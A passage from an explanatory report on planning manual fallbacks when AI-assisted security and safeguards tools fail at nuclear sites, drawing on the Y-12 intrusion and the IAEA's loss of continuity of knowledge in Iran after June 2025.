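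Managers also have to consider outages together. If a site has ten protective devices and each is out of service 5% of the time, at least one will be out about 40% of the time. Most combinations may be harmless, but a broken camera and a disabled door alarm on the same route could leave that route unprotected. Managers at Y-12 never assessed their daily list for such combinations. A simple rule would be to stop work in an area, or post guards there, when two protective devices on one route are out.

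### A fallback for each use

The checklists by Baweja and colleagues call for backup methods but leave each site to work out the times and staff numbers from its own workload.

Suppose 2,000 people arrive in the busiest hour at the gate with 5,000 entries a day, and a guard needs 20 seconds to compare each one with a badge and a stored photograph. That is about 11 hours of work, so the site needs 12 guards to keep up. Six guards would take nearly two hours. A plan for manual badge checks is therefore incomplete unless it includes a source of extra guards or a list of shifts that will start later.

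The table gives possible arrangements for the imagined site and for an inspectorate. The numbers are illustrative and should be replaced with measurements from exercises. The time column shows how soon the substitute must start and how long it may continue before managers must stop the activity or approve a new plan.

| Use | Safe state on failure | Manual substitute | Time allowed | Staff needed | Exercise | Closing the gap in the records |
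|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and documents | No new badges | Call issuers and compare faces in person | Next working day; one month | Two vetting officers | Every three months | Recheck approvals since the last good test |
| Trustworthiness | Nobody's access changes because of a score | An officer reads the whole file | Next working day; no limit | One officer for every five files a day | Some files every month | Review files that the software helped to decide |
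| Behaviour observation | Nobody enters sensitive rooms alone | Two guards at each room, plus supervisors' reports | Ten minutes; 24 hours | Two guards per room | Every month | Compare door records with rosters and work orders |
| Impairment detection | Nobody starts armed duty unchecked | A supervisor's check and a breath test | Before the shift; one month | Four supervisors for 100 guards | Every month | Review incidents; nobody can test past shifts |
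| Gate | Entry closed, emergency exits free | Guards compare badges, faces and a staff list | Five minutes; 24 hours | 12 guards in the busiest hour | One shift a month | Copy in the paper log and count who is inside |
| Patrol robot | Robot stops clear of exits | Guards patrol at irregular times | 15 minutes; one week | Two guards | Every month | Inspect the route and read the fixed sensors |
| Material accounting | No shipments from an area without a valid balance | Statistical tests and a physical count | Same day; until the next balance | Two accountants and a measurement team | At each balance | Re-enter transactions and measure again |
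| Image review | No conclusion from unreviewed footage | Inspectors review every motion event | Within the detection deadline for that material | About ten hours per facility for six months of footage | At each review, on a sample | Review the stored recordings |
| Sorting of information | No claim that a search found nothing | Keyword searches and reading | One week; three months | Two analysts per State team | Every six months | Search the backlog once the tool works |

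Time limits matter because a substitute can become very expensive. Keeping two guards at one post day and night for six months, the length of the Y-12 camera outage, would take more than 8,700 guard-hours. A site that cannot staff those hours will probably do less than its plan requires. It should compare the cost of the guards with that of a spare camera before a camera fails.

Exercises should come without warning and use the people who would be on duty. Advance knowledge can easily spoil them. A month after the Y-12 intrusion, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General, an inspector found a copy of a security knowledge test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the night before guards were due to take it. Exercises on AI failure should also include a silent failure. The tester could disable detection but leave the screen running, then measure how long the staff take to notice.

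CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also want developers to consider how control passes from the AI to a person, and when and how it returns. The site knows when an announced failure began, but it has to assume that a silent one began just after the last test the system passed, and review everything since then. It cannot do this if it tests every month but deletes recordings after two weeks. Sites should therefore keep recordings for longer than the interval between tests plus the time needed to review them.

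The system should pass that same test before it returns to service. Restarting the program is not enough, since the restart may restore the software without restoring whatever had stopped it detecting events. (One camera that Y-12 repaired after the intrusion broke down again within days.)

### What no backup can replay

If review software fails, inspectors can go back to the recordings, and more staff or better software can complete the analysis later. But if the camera fails or a State removes it, there is nothing to review, and neither staff nor software can recover the missing data. Arms Control Today's *Beyond Access* (2026) calls the loss of access, monitoring data or records the real test of the safeguards system.

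In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites. Iran soon suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities of 25 kg each.

Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but in November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the affected sites. In January 2026 it was still asking for reports and access. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying in September that there would be no predictable situation "unless we can work together again". By then, more than a year had passed, whereas the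 agency aims to detect a diversion of this kind of material within one month.

Satellite images can show vehicles at a tunnel entrance, and AI can help analysts notice them sooner, but neither can show whether a container inside still holds uranium, or how much. To re-establish that, inspectors have to find the containers, some of which may be damaged or under rubble, then identify them, weigh them and measure the uranium's enrichment.

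Even then, the new measurement may leave questions. Suppose inspectors found 430 kg at the same enrichment. The missing 10.9 kg would contain about 6.5 kg of uranium-235, roughly a quarter of a significant quantity. It could be buried, lost in the bombing or hidden elsewhere, and inspectors could not tell which from the measurement alone. They would need Iran's records of every movement since June 2025 and independent evidence to check them against.

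Inspections cannot recover all the information lost when monitoring stops. Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to monitoring data on its production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2021, and had the agency's cameras removed in 2022. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but not any it made off camera and does not declare. The IAEA has said it will not be able to restore its continuity of knowledge about that production.
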